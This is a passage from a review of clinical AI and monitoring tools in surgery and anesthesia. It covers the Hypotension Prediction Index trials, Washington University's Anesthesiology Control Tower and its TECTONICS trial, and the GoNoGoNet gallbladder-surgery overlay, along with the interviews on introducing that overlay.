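| Maheshwari and colleagues | 214 | Authors later suggested an earlier alarm and simpler steps | Not reduced | Too few patients to judge |
| Lai and colleagues | 60 | Alarm at 85, act within 2 minutes | 3 minutes vs. 59 | Too few patients to judge |
| Habicher and colleagues | 150 | Alarm at 70, stepwise treatment | Reduced | 6.7% vs. 4.2% |
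| Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues | 917 | Alarm at 80, treat the likely cause | Not measured | 6.1% vs. 7.0% (moderate or severe) |

In the large trial, other complications were no less common with the index either, affecting 31.9% of patients in the index group and 29.7% in the other. Five patients died within 30 days in the index group and four in the other, and the median hospital stay was six days in both. The index did change treatment, as clinicians gave drugs to support the circulation to 89% of patients in the index group, compared with 77% in the other. Edwards had no part in the trial, although several of the researchers had received fees from the company for other work.

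This is good evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of kidney injury, from 10% to 5%. Their result is compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase. A trial would need roughly 12,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a difference as small as the one they observed.

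Trials that measure only hypotension need far fewer patients. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* pooled eleven trials with 789 patients in total, fewer than in the large trial alone. On average, the index shortened hypotension by 16 minutes. But the results varied widely between trials, and about 90% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so a hospital can infer little from the average about what to expect. The trials used different alarm thresholds and treatment plans, and their comparison groups received different care.

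The most favorable figures come from a study with no comparison group. *Intraoperative hypotension* (Kouz, 2024) describes a European registry of 749 patients monitored with the index. It measured the depth and duration of hypotension together by multiplying the number of mmHg below 65 by the minutes spent there, then dividing by the length of the operation in minutes. Ten minutes at 55 mmHg during a 200-minute operation would score 0.5. The registry average was 0.03, compared with 0.44 in an earlier trial of patients monitored without the index. Differences in hospitals, patients and habits could explain much of the gap. Edwards funded the registry, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, and the researchers called for randomized trials.

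### Why less hypotension may not help patients

The simplest explanation for the large trial's result is that the index didn't reduce hypotension there. Nobody can check this, because Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues did not collect blood pressure data during the operations. They also did not record how closely clinicians followed the protocol, but they point to the greater use of drugs as a sign that clinicians did respond.

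Another possibility is that the index mainly prevents the less harmful kind of hypotension. Saugel and colleagues report that most of the harm seems to come from short periods of very low pressure, not from long periods of moderately low pressure. If the index mainly stops pressure from falling slightly too low, to 63 mmHg for example, it would reduce measured hypotension without preventing much kidney injury. Pressure may also fall too low after the operation, when nobody is watching the index.

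Low blood pressure may also be partly a sign of illness rather than a cause of complications. *Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients*, an analysis of the European registry, found that hypotension and kidney injury were associated even after adjusting for age, existing kidney disease and the length of the operation. But sicker patients could still be more prone to both for reasons it did not adjust for.

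Trials comparing pressure targets without the index can test this more directly. Saugel and colleagues describe one with 458 patients in which a target of at least 75 mmHg, instead of 60, cut the median time below 65 from 23 minutes to 9. Complications affected 48% of patients with the higher target and 52% with the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a trial of 7,490 patients, major complications occurred in 14% with a target of 80 and 14% with a target of 60. However, in a trial of 298 patients, keeping each patient's pressure close to its resting level reduced organ problems from 52% to 38%. If that result holds up, the right target may depend on the patient, whereas the index predicts drops below 65 mmHg for everyone.

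Treatment could also cancel out some of the benefit. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which patients who received a lot of vasopressors and little fluid had more kidney injury.

### Decisions that anesthesia clinicians could inform

Choosing the alarm threshold is partly a medical judgment. Because the index follows the pressure so closely, lowering its alarm threshold from 85 to 70 in effect means starting treatment at a higher pressure. This gives more warning but also more false alarms. Among the pressure alarms that Rellum and colleagues tested, raising the threshold from 70 to 75 mmHg doubled the warning time and cut the share of correct alarms from 32% to 20%. A clinician might accept that trade-off for a patient with weak kidneys, but not for one in whom high pressure could cause bleeding.

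How much warning is enough depends on the treatment. Two or three minutes is long enough to inject a vasopressor, but fluid takes longer to give. Clinicians also have information that the software lacks. Szrama and colleagues point out that the index can't predict when a surgeon will release a clamp on the aorta, which can make the pressure drop suddenly. An anesthesiologist can ask the surgeon. If surgeons and anesthesiologists helped write the treatment plan, it could specify when to ignore the alarm.

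There is some evidence of consultation, mostly on questions other than the index. The recommended minimum blood pressure of 60 mmHg came from a panel of experts in perioperative medicine, who used a modified Delphi process. The panel then asked attendees at a medical congress to vote anonymously, and 97% of the 100 who voted on that recommendation agreed. Before the large Spanish trial, 30 experts completed a Delphi questionnaire about research priorities in the field, but it is unknown whether they influenced the alarm threshold of 80.

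In *Feasibility of Hypotension Prediction Index-Guided Monitoring for Epidural Labor Analgesia*, Aloziem, Lin and colleagues (2025) did ask patients and nurses for their views. On Maheshwari and colleagues' advice, they lowered the threshold to 75 and simplified the treatment plan, then tried the monitoring with 30 women who had epidurals during labor. The women and their nurses rated it at 4 or more out of 5 for acceptability, suitability and feasibility, but they gave these ratings at the end of the monitoring period, when the threshold and treatment steps were already fixed. There was no significant difference in how quickly clinicians treated hypotension.

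Michard and colleagues attribute the standard threshold of 85 to the developers. It is unknown whether the developers consulted practicing anesthesia clinicians about it, or whether anyone asked the clinicians in these trials how many false alarms they would tolerate. Clinicians' tolerance for false alarms also matters for remote anesthesia support. Rellum and colleagues state that they did not consider it feasible to involve patients or the public in designing their study. Patients could, however, say whether they would accept extra drugs during an operation for an unproven benefit.

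## The Anesthesiology Control Tower: a service refined with its users

The Hypotension Prediction Index alerts the clinician beside the patient, who has to decide whether to act. At Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, researchers from Washington University gave part of that job to a second team in another building. This team, the Anesthesiology Control Tower, started in 2016. It monitored dozens of operating rooms at once, reviewed automatic alerts and contacted the rooms about the ones that seemed important. The researchers tested the service with its users and revised its software seven times. They then compared it with usual care in 71,927 operations and found that patients did no better with it.

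The tower needed at least an anesthesiologist and a research coordinator. A trainee doctor, a nurse anesthetist (a nurse who specializes in giving anesthetics) and a student could join them. Extra monitoring could plausibly help because anesthesiologists at the hospital supervise several rooms at a time, usually three when nurse anesthetists are giving the anesthetics, so they can't be at every patient's side.

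### From the monitor to the tower and back

Readings from the patient's monitors go into the hospital's electronic records and into AlertWatch, a program that checks them, along with test results and medical history, against simple rules, such as a lower limit for blood pressure. If something breaks a rule, an alert appears on a dashboard that covers every operation under way. A clinician in the tower looks through the patient's records and decides whether to silence the alert or pass it on. The clinician phones the operating room about urgent alerts and sends text messages about others, and the clinicians there decide what to do.

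*A watchful eye*, Liebendorfer's article in the university's magazine, describes the case of a 64-year-old patient called Linda, who had told staff that she had no drug allergies, although she remembered a childhood rash after penicillin. Minutes after she received a related antibiotic, her nurse anesthetist saw a message from the tower warning of a possible severe allergic reaction. The nurse anesthetist called the tower, whose staff explained that Linda's vital signs and history fitted that diagnosis. Linda's blood pressure was falling, so the nurse anesthetist halted the operation and treated her while the tower sent for a doctor on call for emergencies. One case can't show whether the nurse anesthetist would have recognized the reaction without the message.

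Most messages were more routine. In the main trial, the tower's staff recorded why they had contacted the operating room about 1,932 patients in the intervention group. Blood glucose was a reason for 44% of these patients, temperature for 26%, antibiotics for 13% and low blood pressure for 5%. For glucose, the staff usually advised measuring it when convenient.

The staff also wrote case reviews without waiting for an alert. They read a patient's records and anesthetic plan, then sent the operating room a summary of the risks and some recommendations. In *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System*, King, Abraham and colleagues (2019) planned these reviews as the first contact with each room and encouraged clinicians to reply if they thought the staff had misjudged a risk.

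### What machine learning contributed

The alerts came from rules, but machine learning helped the staff choose which patients to review. Models developed from the records of about 110,000 patients estimated each patient's risk of death and other complications. The staff could consult these estimates and a general score for how complex the patient was, but they made the final choice.

The protocol reports an AUROC of 0.88 for the model that predicts death. The model could identify about half of the patients who would die while wrongly flagging about 5% of the others. If 200 out of 10,000 patients die, it would flag 100 of them and 490 survivors, so five out of six flags would be false. That many false flags would be a nuisance in an alarm, but the model is more useful for deciding whose records to read first, because half of the deaths would be among the 6% of patients it flags.

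In *Anesthesiology Control Tower*, a final report to the project's first funder, Avidan explains that the predictions might help staff spend more time on the patients at highest risk, find more ways to reduce that risk, and so prevent complications. These steps depend on people, so a high AUROC isn't evidence for any of them. The main trial didn't test the steps separately either. It compared usual care with a whole service of staff, rules, messages and predictions, so its result can't show whether the algorithms themselves helped.

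### Seven revisions

In *Anesthesiology Control Tower—Feasibility Assessment to Support Translation (ACTFAST)*, Murray-Torres, Casarella and colleagues (2019) first watched 15 anesthesiologists use the tower's software for 20 minutes each while thinking aloud. They found 155 usability problems. Three participants got stuck until a researcher helped them. Eight had trouble understanding what an alert meant or why it mattered, and seven couldn't tell which alerts were most urgent, including one who had to guess whether red was worse than black.

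Twelve of the participants made 51 suggestions in total, mostly about the content of the alerts. The researchers revised the software seven times, changing the display, the alerts and their order of priority. Participants considered only 27% of alerts significant or potentially significant with the first version, compared with between 56% and 73% with later versions. This is good evidence that the revisions removed many unimportant alerts for the tower's staff, but it doesn't show that acting on the remaining alerts would help patients.

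Next, 14 anesthesiologists used the software for whole working days, without contacting the operating rooms. They dealt with an average of 176 alerts a day from 55 patients, and about 40% of the alerts were repeats. Across both rounds of testing, the software scored an average of 66 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 70 counts as sufficient. It averaged 63 in first sessions and 70 in repeat sessions. Murray-Torres and colleagues conclude that satisfaction reached an acceptable level through revision and testing, but participants may simply have become used to the software.

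Finally, the researchers interviewed ten clinicians who might receive the messages, four anesthesiologists and six nurse anesthetists. All ten could think of situations where the tower would help, such as when one anesthesiologist is covering several busy rooms. But many felt it conflicted with their professional autonomy. Some expected the tower to tell them things they already knew, or to add work because they would have to explain the patient to someone who knew less. Several questioned whether the hospital needed a control tower at all.

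In response to the concerns about autonomy and professional roles, the researchers added nurse anesthetists and student nurse anesthetists to the tower's staff, which had been all doctors. This made the staff more like the teams they advised, but it didn't address the concern that the tower's advice would be redundant. The researchers also couldn't make the hospital's separate record systems work together, so the staff had to open each patient's file in several programs. The hospital later replaced these systems with a single one.

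The doctors-only plan had also kept nurse anesthetists out of the first two rounds of testing. No surgeons took part in any of the three rounds, although a message from the tower can stop an operation, as it did in Linda's case.

### A pilot that changed one measure

*An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures* (King, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot trial with 26,254 patients that ran from April 2017 to June 2019. The service kept changing during the pilot. At first the staff phoned the operating rooms about alerts, but after a new records system arrived in 2018, they sent messages about anything that wasn't urgent and put more effort into case reviews. An early version of the software gave an alert whenever mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg. Later versions had adjustable thresholds and tracked how long the pressure had been low.

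The number of alerts rose from about 19,000 before the new records system to 107,000 after it, because the researchers had added new kinds of alert and the data updated more often. Over the same period, the share of intervention cases in which tower staff contacted the operating room fell from 15% to 11%, so people still did much of the filtering.

The tower improved neither of the pilot's two main measures, which were whether patients were warm enough at the end of surgery and whether patients with diabetes had acceptable blood glucose. About 66% of patients in the intervention group were warm enough, compared with 67% in the control group, and 86% had acceptable glucose in both groups. Clinicians did measure glucose in more of the patients who needed it, 69% compared with 64%. But they were no more likely to give insulin according to the guidelines, which may explain why glucose levels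 didn't improve.

*The Anesthesiology Control Tower*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded the pilot, reports that the tower improved both compliance with standards of care and measures such as blood pressure, temperature and glucose control. The published results support this only for glucose measurement.

Avidan wrote in 2020 that the tower would have to improve at least one measure of care during surgery before anyone could expect an effect on patients afterwards. The main trial had already begun on July 1, 2019, the day after the pilot ended, and the researchers didn't analyze the pilot's outcomes until 2021. The pilot showed that they could run the service and recruit thousands of patients, but its outcome results came too late to influence the decision to start the main trial.

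### Observing the work and surveying the public

For *An ethnographic study on the impact of a novel telemedicine-based support system*, Abraham, Meng and colleagues (2022) shadowed clinicians in the tower and operating rooms during 83 operations and interviewed ten of them. The software produced 469 alerts, and the tower clinicians sent 280 recommendations. Clinicians valued having backup and a fresh perspective on their decisions. But messages sometimes came at a bad time, and people in both places made mistakes such as lapses of attention or memory. The researchers suggested tailoring the content and timing of messages and making more use of predictions to plan ahead.

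The consultation with patients was more limited. For *Exploring patient perspectives on telemedicine monitoring within the operating room* (2021), Abraham, Meng and colleagues surveyed 324 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants generally supported remote monitoring. They were more comfortable with clinicians they knew than with strangers, and with a team in their own hospital or health system than with one abroad. They worried about wrong assessments, disagreements between the remote and operating room teams, and technical failures. The researchers recommended backup plans, strict privacy standards and better information for patients.

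The average age in this survey was 34, compared with 57 in the main trial, so the participants were a poor match for the patients the tower monitored. Those patients had no individual say because the ethics board had waived consent, judging the risk to be minimal. The researchers say the observation study and the survey led to further changes to the service, but their account of the trial doesn't specify what changed. They also describe the service as stable during the main trial, unlike in the pilot. Keeping it stable would have limited how much they could change once the main trial had started.

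Acceptance among clinicians seems to have grown. Liebendorfer quotes Avidan, by then head of the anesthesiology department, as saying that most of the early skepticism had "evaporated." The university had already expanded the tower into a larger innovation center, before anyone knew whether the tower helped patients.

### The TECTONICS trial

*Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial, TECTONICS, which ran until January 31, 2023. Every day, a computer randomly assigned each operating room, and all patients who had surgery there that day, to the tower's support or to usual care. The tower's staff watched both groups but were supposed to contact the usual-care rooms only if a patient might be in immediate danger.

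Each room had only about two eligible operations a day, so the similarity between patients in the same room barely increased the number of patients the trial needed. But the same clinicians treated patients in both trial groups, sometimes on the same day. Randomizing whole hospitals, as Mascagni and colleagues prefer, would have avoided this.

There were four main outcomes. In the table, a relative risk below 1 favors the tower.

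| Outcome | Tower | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 630 of 35,302 (1.8%) | 649 of 36,625 (1.8%) | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a 13% reduction to a 16% increase, or roughly two fewer to three more deaths per 1,000 patients. For kidney injury, which is more common, the trial makes a reduction of more than 8% unlikely. The tower also did not significantly change any secondary measure, including temperature, blood glucose, low blood pressure and whether patients received repeat antibiotic doses on time.

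In the protocol, the researchers planned to enroll 40,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.5%. They later raised the target to 80,000 because more patients were eligible than expected and they wanted to detect smaller effects. The trial could still have missed a real benefit because few patients had an alert that changed their care.

### How an effect becomes diluted

The tower contacted the operating room about an alert in 6.5% of intervention cases. In a random sample of these cases, the recommendations were actionable in 69%, and clinicians followed them in 51%. This suggests that clinicians acted on an alert for about 3.3% of patients in the intervention group (6.5% × 51%).

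Suppose, for illustration, that these patients would otherwise have had a 5% risk of death, almost three times the average, and that acting on the alert halved that risk. This would be a remarkably large effect for a text message or a phone call.

| Out of 10,000 patients in the intervention group | Number |
|---|---|
| Tower contacts the operating room about an alert | 650 |
| Clinicians follow the recommendation | about 330 |
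| Deaths expected among these patients without the alert | about 17 |
| Deaths prevented if the alert halves the risk | about 8 |

Preventing eight deaths per 10,000 patients would lower overall mortality from about 1.80% to 1.72%. In a group the size of the trial's, that would be about 29 fewer deaths. But the number of deaths in such a group typically varies by about 25 through chance, so nobody could tell the benefit from luck. A trial would need about 400,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, more than ten times as many as TECTONICS had.

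This example leaves out the written case reviews. The tower sent reviews with recommendations in 27% of intervention cases, so dilution is a weaker explanation for their lack of effect. If these patients had a 3% risk of death and the reviews had halved it, overall mortality would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points. The trial's confidence interval makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But if the reviews had prevented a fifth of these deaths, mortality would have fallen by only 0.16 points, and the trial could have missed it. The researchers didn't measure how often clinicians followed the advice in the reviews, because there are many ways to change an anesthetic plan.

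### Why patients did no better

Low contact and incomplete adherence would both have hidden a benefit from the alerts, but full adherence alone wouldn't have revealed it. In the example, it would have lowered mortality by 0.16 points, still too little to detect. In 31 of every 100 sampled cases, the recommendations weren't actionable. If clinicians followed only actionable ones, they followed about three quarters of those, so reluctance to take advice may not have been the main problem. Better timing might have made more of the advice usable, which fits the complaints in Abraham and colleagues' observation study.

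Spillover to the control group could also have hidden a benefit. An anesthesiologist reminded by the tower's staff to check glucose on Monday might remember to do so on Tuesday in a usual-care room. Many of the hospital's anesthesia staff also took turns working in the tower. To address this problem, the protocol included a comparison of the control group with similar patients from before the tower existed. The new records system and the COVID-19 pandemic made that comparison impractical, so any spillover went unmeasured.

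The safety rule caused a more direct kind of spillover. The staff contacted usual-care rooms about low oxygen levels for 14 patients, the same number as in the intervention group, and about low blood pressure for 49 patients, compared with 103 in the intervention group. Withholding these warnings would have been unethical, but giving them meant that the trial couldn't measure the benefit of some of the tower's most urgent calls, including warnings like Linda's.

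Usual care at Barnes-Jewish was also good, which left less room for improvement. Each anesthesiologist supervised relatively few rooms, many specialized in particular kinds of surgery, and about 90% of patients had visited a clinic for assessment before their anesthetic. The clinicians who had expected the advice to be redundant may have been right about their own hospital. The tower operated only during the day on weekdays. It might help more at night or in a hospital with fewer specialists, but the trial provides no evidence of that.

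The advice may also not have helped much. Most alerts concerned matters only weakly connected to the four main outcomes, so even perfect compliance with a reminder about temperature might not prevent many deaths. Observational studies had linked remote support in intensive care to better survival, which was part of the reason for building the tower, but two more recent randomized trials there found no benefit to patients.

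In an exploratory analysis, more of the patients whom the tower's staff reviewed or contacted died than similar patients in usual care. This result is inconclusive because the staff had probably chosen sicker patients for reasons that weren't in the records. The researchers recommend that future trials involve several hospitals, so that some clinicians never receive the tower's advice, and that they include places with fewer safeguards of their own.

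## GoNoGoNet: turning a map of safe dissection into a tool a surgical team can use

GoNoGoNet shows its output directly to the surgeon, whereas in the Anesthesiology Control Tower people filtered the software's alerts before anyone in the operating room saw them. It analyzes live video of gallbladder surgery and colors tissue green where it predicts that dissection (separating and cutting tissue) is safe, and red where it predicts danger. It learned from zones that surgeons drew. Its developers later interviewed surgeons, nurses, engineers and patients about how a hospital should introduce it. A hospital network in Toronto is now testing it in a randomized trial, with no results reported so far.

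### How bile duct injuries happen

The gallbladder stores bile and drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the main bile duct. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the artery beside it. Cutting the main duct by mistake can cause bile leaks, infection, scarring and liver damage, and the patient may need several more procedures. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put the rate of major injuries at 0.15% to 0.36%. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, report that Japan alone had nearly 119,000 of these operations in 2023. At that rate, Japan would have about 180 to 430 major injuries a year.

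Most of these injuries begin with a visual illusion, so the standard precaution, the critical view of safety, is a visual check. Strasberg and colleagues described it in 1995 with three criteria. The surgeon has to clear fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. The triangle lies between the cystic duct, the duct coming out of the liver and the underside of the liver.

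Surgeons rarely achieve this view (9% to 16% of operations in the audits that Mascagni and colleagues cite), and many seem to believe they have when they haven't. Sonoda and colleagues cite a study in which the written notes recorded the view in 72% of operations, but reviewers could confirm it on video in only 35%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because severe inflammation can make the view dangerous or impossible to reach.

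Mascagni, Rodríguez-Luna and colleagues (2021), in *Intraoperative time out to promote the implementation of the critical view*, assessed videos of 343 operations to study a cheap remedy, a short pause before the surgeon cuts. Stopping for five seconds to recall best practice tripled the rate at which surgeons achieved the view, according to the announcement quoted in SurgRob's *AI for safer surgery* (2021). A hospital considering software for this problem would want to know whether it works better than the pause.

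### How surgeons' drawings became zones

GoNoGoNet works earlier in the operation than a check of the critical view, while the surgeon is still clearing the triangle. Madani, Namazi and colleagues developed it from surgeons' annotations in *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance* (2020). *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Fernicola, Palomba and colleagues, 2024) describes how they took ten frames from each of 290 videos from American and European hospitals, all from before the surgeon clipped and cut the cystic duct and artery. On each frame, three expert surgeons marked the liver, the gallbladder, the triangle, and the areas where they considered dissection safe or unsafe. A fourth surgeon, a specialist in the liver and bile ducts, reviewed the markings.

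The safe area, or Go zone, lies inside the triangle near the lower edge of the gallbladder. The No-Go zone covers the deepest part of the triangle and the tissue around the main ducts and blood vessels of the liver. The model estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to each zone, and the software colors the pixel if that probability passes a threshold. Tissue that belongs to neither zone stays uncolored.

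Annotation is a form of stakeholder involvement, and it gives surgeons more influence than an interview does, because their drawings define what counts as correct. But the annotators decided only where the safe zone ends, not whether a colored zone is a good way to help a surgeon or who should be able to switch it off.

Surgeons also disagree about where the safe zone ends. In *Validation of an artificial intelligence platform for the guidance of safe laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Laplante, Namazi and colleagues (2023) tested the model against six other experts, all experienced surgeons from a task force on safe gallbladder surgery. Each drew the zones freehand, and the researchers combined the drawings according to how far they agreed on each pixel. This gives a single reference for scoring the model but hides how much the surgeons disagreed. If the rule were a simple majority, for example,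 tissue that four of the six surgeons considered safe would count the same as tissue that all six did.

Sonoda and colleagues criticize GoNoGoNet's zones as subjective. Their own software marks an alert zone whose border runs between anatomical landmarks named in international guidelines. But one of those landmarks is hidden at the start of the operation, so their annotators still had to use judgment, imagining its position partly by looking at later images. On the test images, the overlap between the model's alert zone and one drawn by another expert was about 0.83 (a Dice coefficient converted from a related measure). GoNoGoNet's No-Go zone scored 0.80 against its outside panel, but the two tests used different videos, so they can't show which definition is better.

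The problem is wider than these two products. The surgical society SAGES reports in its *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) that research groups had been training models on inconsistent labels, often from few annotators or from non-experts. SAGES set out to create a shared set of expert labels for the critical view.

### What the scores mean on the screen

Madani and colleagues evaluated the model by ten-fold cross-validation, as UCSF's *Evaluating the Future Role of Surgical AI in the Operating Room* explains. They trained it on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing. Laplante and colleagues tested it on 47 new frames from 25 operations by nine surgeons in three countries.

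| | Go zone (green) | No-Go zone (red) |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient in cross-validation | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Dice coefficient against the outside panel | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Share of the panel's zone that the model colored | 52% | 80% |
| Share of the model's zone that the panel agreed with | 70% | 84% |
| Share of all pixels that were correct | 92% | 92% |

The last row is the least informative. The other figures imply that the panel's Go zone covered only about 11% of the picture, so a model that never marked anything as Go would still get about 89% of the pixels right.

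The model left almost half of the panel's Go zone uncolored, which may lead surgeons to lose time or stop paying attention to the overlay. The more worrying errors are that 20% of the panel's No-Go zone wasn't red and that 30% of the green area lay outside the panel's Go zone, although some of that tissue may have been harmless. The scores varied a lot between frames, and 47 frames can't represent everything surgeons encounter.

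In *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) applied GoNoGoNet to videos of 11 operations in which the surgeon had injured a bile duct, and 11 operations on inflamed gallbladders that experts considered safe. The share of instrument contacts outside the green Go zone was 34 percentage points higher in the operations with an injury than in the safe ones. The researchers then checked which zone each injury happened in, using the highest threshold for green, which makes the green area as small as possible. Four of the injuries happened in the red zone, five in uncolored tissue and two in the green zone.

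A surgeon who treated red as the only warning would therefore have been warned about four of the 11 injuries. Staying inside the green would have avoided nine, with the other two occurring in green areas, but it would also make the operation harder because the model leaves so much safe tissue uncolored. Whoever introduces GoNoGoNet has to tell surgeons what uncolored tissue means. Eleven cases are too few for precise estimates, and a recording can't show whether the surgeon would have acted on the overlay.

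### The SMART-OR interviews

In the preprint *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues tried to find out what a hospital would need to do before using a tool like GoNoGoNet. Between November 2023 and August 2024, they interviewed ten surgeons, two surgical trainees, six nurses and two biomedical engineers in video calls averaging 29 minutes. They looked for people with varied experience and attitudes toward AI, asked participants to suggest others, and stopped when three interviews in a row produced no new themes. Six patients from a database of research volunteers took part in two one-hour focus groups. All participants watched video demonstrations of GoNoGoNet and received an explanation in everyday language.

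Two researchers separately labeled each passage of the transcripts by topic. They started with categories based on the stages of introducing a new program and added more as new ideas came up. They then drafted the framework and asked for comments before finishing it.

The figures above come from the results section, but the abstract gives 22 staff interviews and eight patients. The abstract may have counted all the staff invited, since the reported recruitment rate for staff is 91%, and 20 is 91% of 22. The methods section describes two focus groups of four patients each, so two patients may not have turned up. Lia and colleagues do not explain either difference. The preprint's listing on Sciety still gives the abstract's figures, and no corrected or journal version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The preprint is also inconsistent about where staff worked. It describes a single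 academic institution, but reports practice settings across Canada and the United States and places six of the 20 staff in community hospitals.

These discrepancies matter less than they would in a survey, because the study was meant to gather ideas, not estimate percentages, but they make it hard to tell how many kinds of hospital the ideas came from.

Surgeons thought a warning could interrupt a routine operation at the right time, which one of them called "a slow-down moment." Surgeons and trainees thought the colored zones would help with teaching, and participants also wanted to use them to review recordings. Participants' main worry was overreliance. One surgeon asked whether a colleague might feel falsely reassured by a green zone and then cut a bile duct. Others worried about distraction, and they disagreed about whether using the tool would protect a surgeon in court or make a lawsuit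 more likely.

Lia and colleagues grouped the requirements into five themes:

- **Intuitive design:** the tool should be easy to set up and read, and should look like advice, not an order.
- **Adequate training:** each profession should learn what it needs for its own work.
- **Maximizing adaptability:** the display and equipment should suit different surgeons and rooms.
- **Ongoing support:** help should be close at hand at first, and the developers should keep responding to feedback.
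- **Fostering buy-in:** respected early users should promote the tool, and using it should not look like a sign of weakness.

The framework groups these requirements by when they apply: before, during or after the tool's introduction. For instance, nurses would have practice sessions before the first operation, and someone from the company or research team would attend the first cases.

### From comments to design choices

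| Request | Who made it | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the overlay on and off to check one's position | Some surgeons | A switch that works without touching anything unsterile |
| Keep the overlay on, or have it appear only near danger | Other surgeons | Several display modes |
| Show only predictions with at least 90% confidence | One surgeon | An adjustable threshold |
| Mark intermediate areas in yellow | Other surgeons | A third color that means "slow down" |
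| Show the overlay to the trainee and plain video to the supervisor | One surgeon | Two screens |
| Provide printed troubleshooting tips and practice outside the operating room | Nurses | Quick-reference cards and rehearsals |
| Make each cable fit an obvious socket | An engineer | Standard connections and a compatibility check |
| Explain how the developers trained and validated the model | One surgeon | A summary of the data, results and known failures |

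Because surgeons differ, Lia and colleagues recommend software that can accommodate many preferences. That seems sensible, but adjustable settings won't resolve some of the conflicts between requests.

An overlay on demand is less distracting, but it helps only when the surgeon thinks to ask for it. A surgeon misled by a visual illusion feels sure of the anatomy and sees no reason to check. A continuous overlay doesn't depend on the surgeon having doubts, but it covers the tissue in color during the long periods when nobody needs it. An automatic alert near danger might be a good compromise, but Cosma and colleagues warn that it is useless if it appears after the dangerous movement has begun. The alert would also have to recognize danger reliably, and only four of the 11 injuries in Khalid and colleagues' study occurred in the red zone.

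One surgeon wanted to toggle the overlay to check that they were still in the Go zone, which is the use other participants feared. Cosma and colleagues advise against any display that seems to give permission to cut, and a green area is hard to read any other way. Colors also differ between products. Sonoda and colleagues' software shows its alert zone in green, so a surgeon who changed hospitals could find that green meant danger.

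The 90% cutoff affects the two zones differently. A higher cutoff shrinks the green area that looks safe, which is cautious, but it also removes red warnings, including some correct ones. A surgeon who wants less clutter might not realize this, so the software should have a separate setting for each color. The percentage could also mislead. About nine in ten pixels given a probability of 90% should be correct, but Cosma and colleagues found that developers of gallbladder software rarely report whether this is true of their models. A yellow zone would show more of the model's uncertainty, but it would also add one more thing to interpret during a difficult dissection.

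Separate screens would let a supervisor watch a trainee without being influenced by the overlay. But a supervisor with only the plain video might not understand why the trainee was heading for the wrong place. Nurses and engineers pointed out that someone has to move the second screen, connect it and find space for it, although it could also solve the problem of incompatible equipment from different companies.

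Each option a surgeon gains is another setting that someone may have to know about. A nurse who prepares the room for three surgeons might need three setup cards, and the engineer who asked for a system where plug A goes into socket A would have more combinations to maintain. Customization also makes testing harder, because if every surgeon in a trial uses different settings, researchers can't tell which settings worked.

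### What the researchers added

Some of the framework's most specific advice goes beyond the reported comments. A nurse asked for the vendor or a researcher to be in the room when the team first used the technology, and participants described moving from help on site to help on call and then to the hospital's ordinary IT support. Lia and colleagues turned this into a schedule:

| Period | Support |
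|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Someone on site for every case |
| Weeks 3–4 | A response within minutes |
| Weeks 5–8 | Scheduled check-ins, and help when needed |
| Month 3 onward | The hospital's usual IT channels |

The preprint reports no comments that mention these periods and no data to support them. A hospital where surgeons used the tool once a month would have hardly any experience with it by week 3. The framework's example of an adjustable threshold comes from one surgeon, who wanted a 90% cutoff. The recommended training for engineers still has the placeholder "XX hours" instead of a number.

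Lia and colleagues also compare two efforts to introduce electronic records. The American health system Kaiser Permanente introduced its records in phases, with doctors in charge, while a British national program imposed one design from above and failed. The comparison supports their advice about involving users, but two cases chosen after the fact are weak evidence. It also concerns adoption, which doesn't guarantee better outcomes for patients. The Anesthesiology Control Tower shows that a hospital can run a service for years without improving them.

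### Whose views are missing

The study's interview guide helps explain why surgeons talked about the display while nurses talked about cables. Interviewers asked only surgeons and trainees when the technology would be useful, how they would use it, whether it could affect patients' outcomes, what would help them interpret the display and what they thought of it. They asked nurses and engineers about the physical setup, adapting the tool to their workplace, barriers, and what would encourage them to use it. A scrub nurse watches the same video as the surgeon and may well have had a view on whether a red zone would make it easier to speak up, but the guide had no such question for nurses.

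Lia and colleagues list no anesthesia clinicians among the participants, although they acknowledge that the whole team has to coordinate. If the overlay makes surgeons pause more often, the anesthetic will last longer. Another screen may also have to go where the anesthesia team works. There were also no hospital managers, who would have to pay for the months of support.

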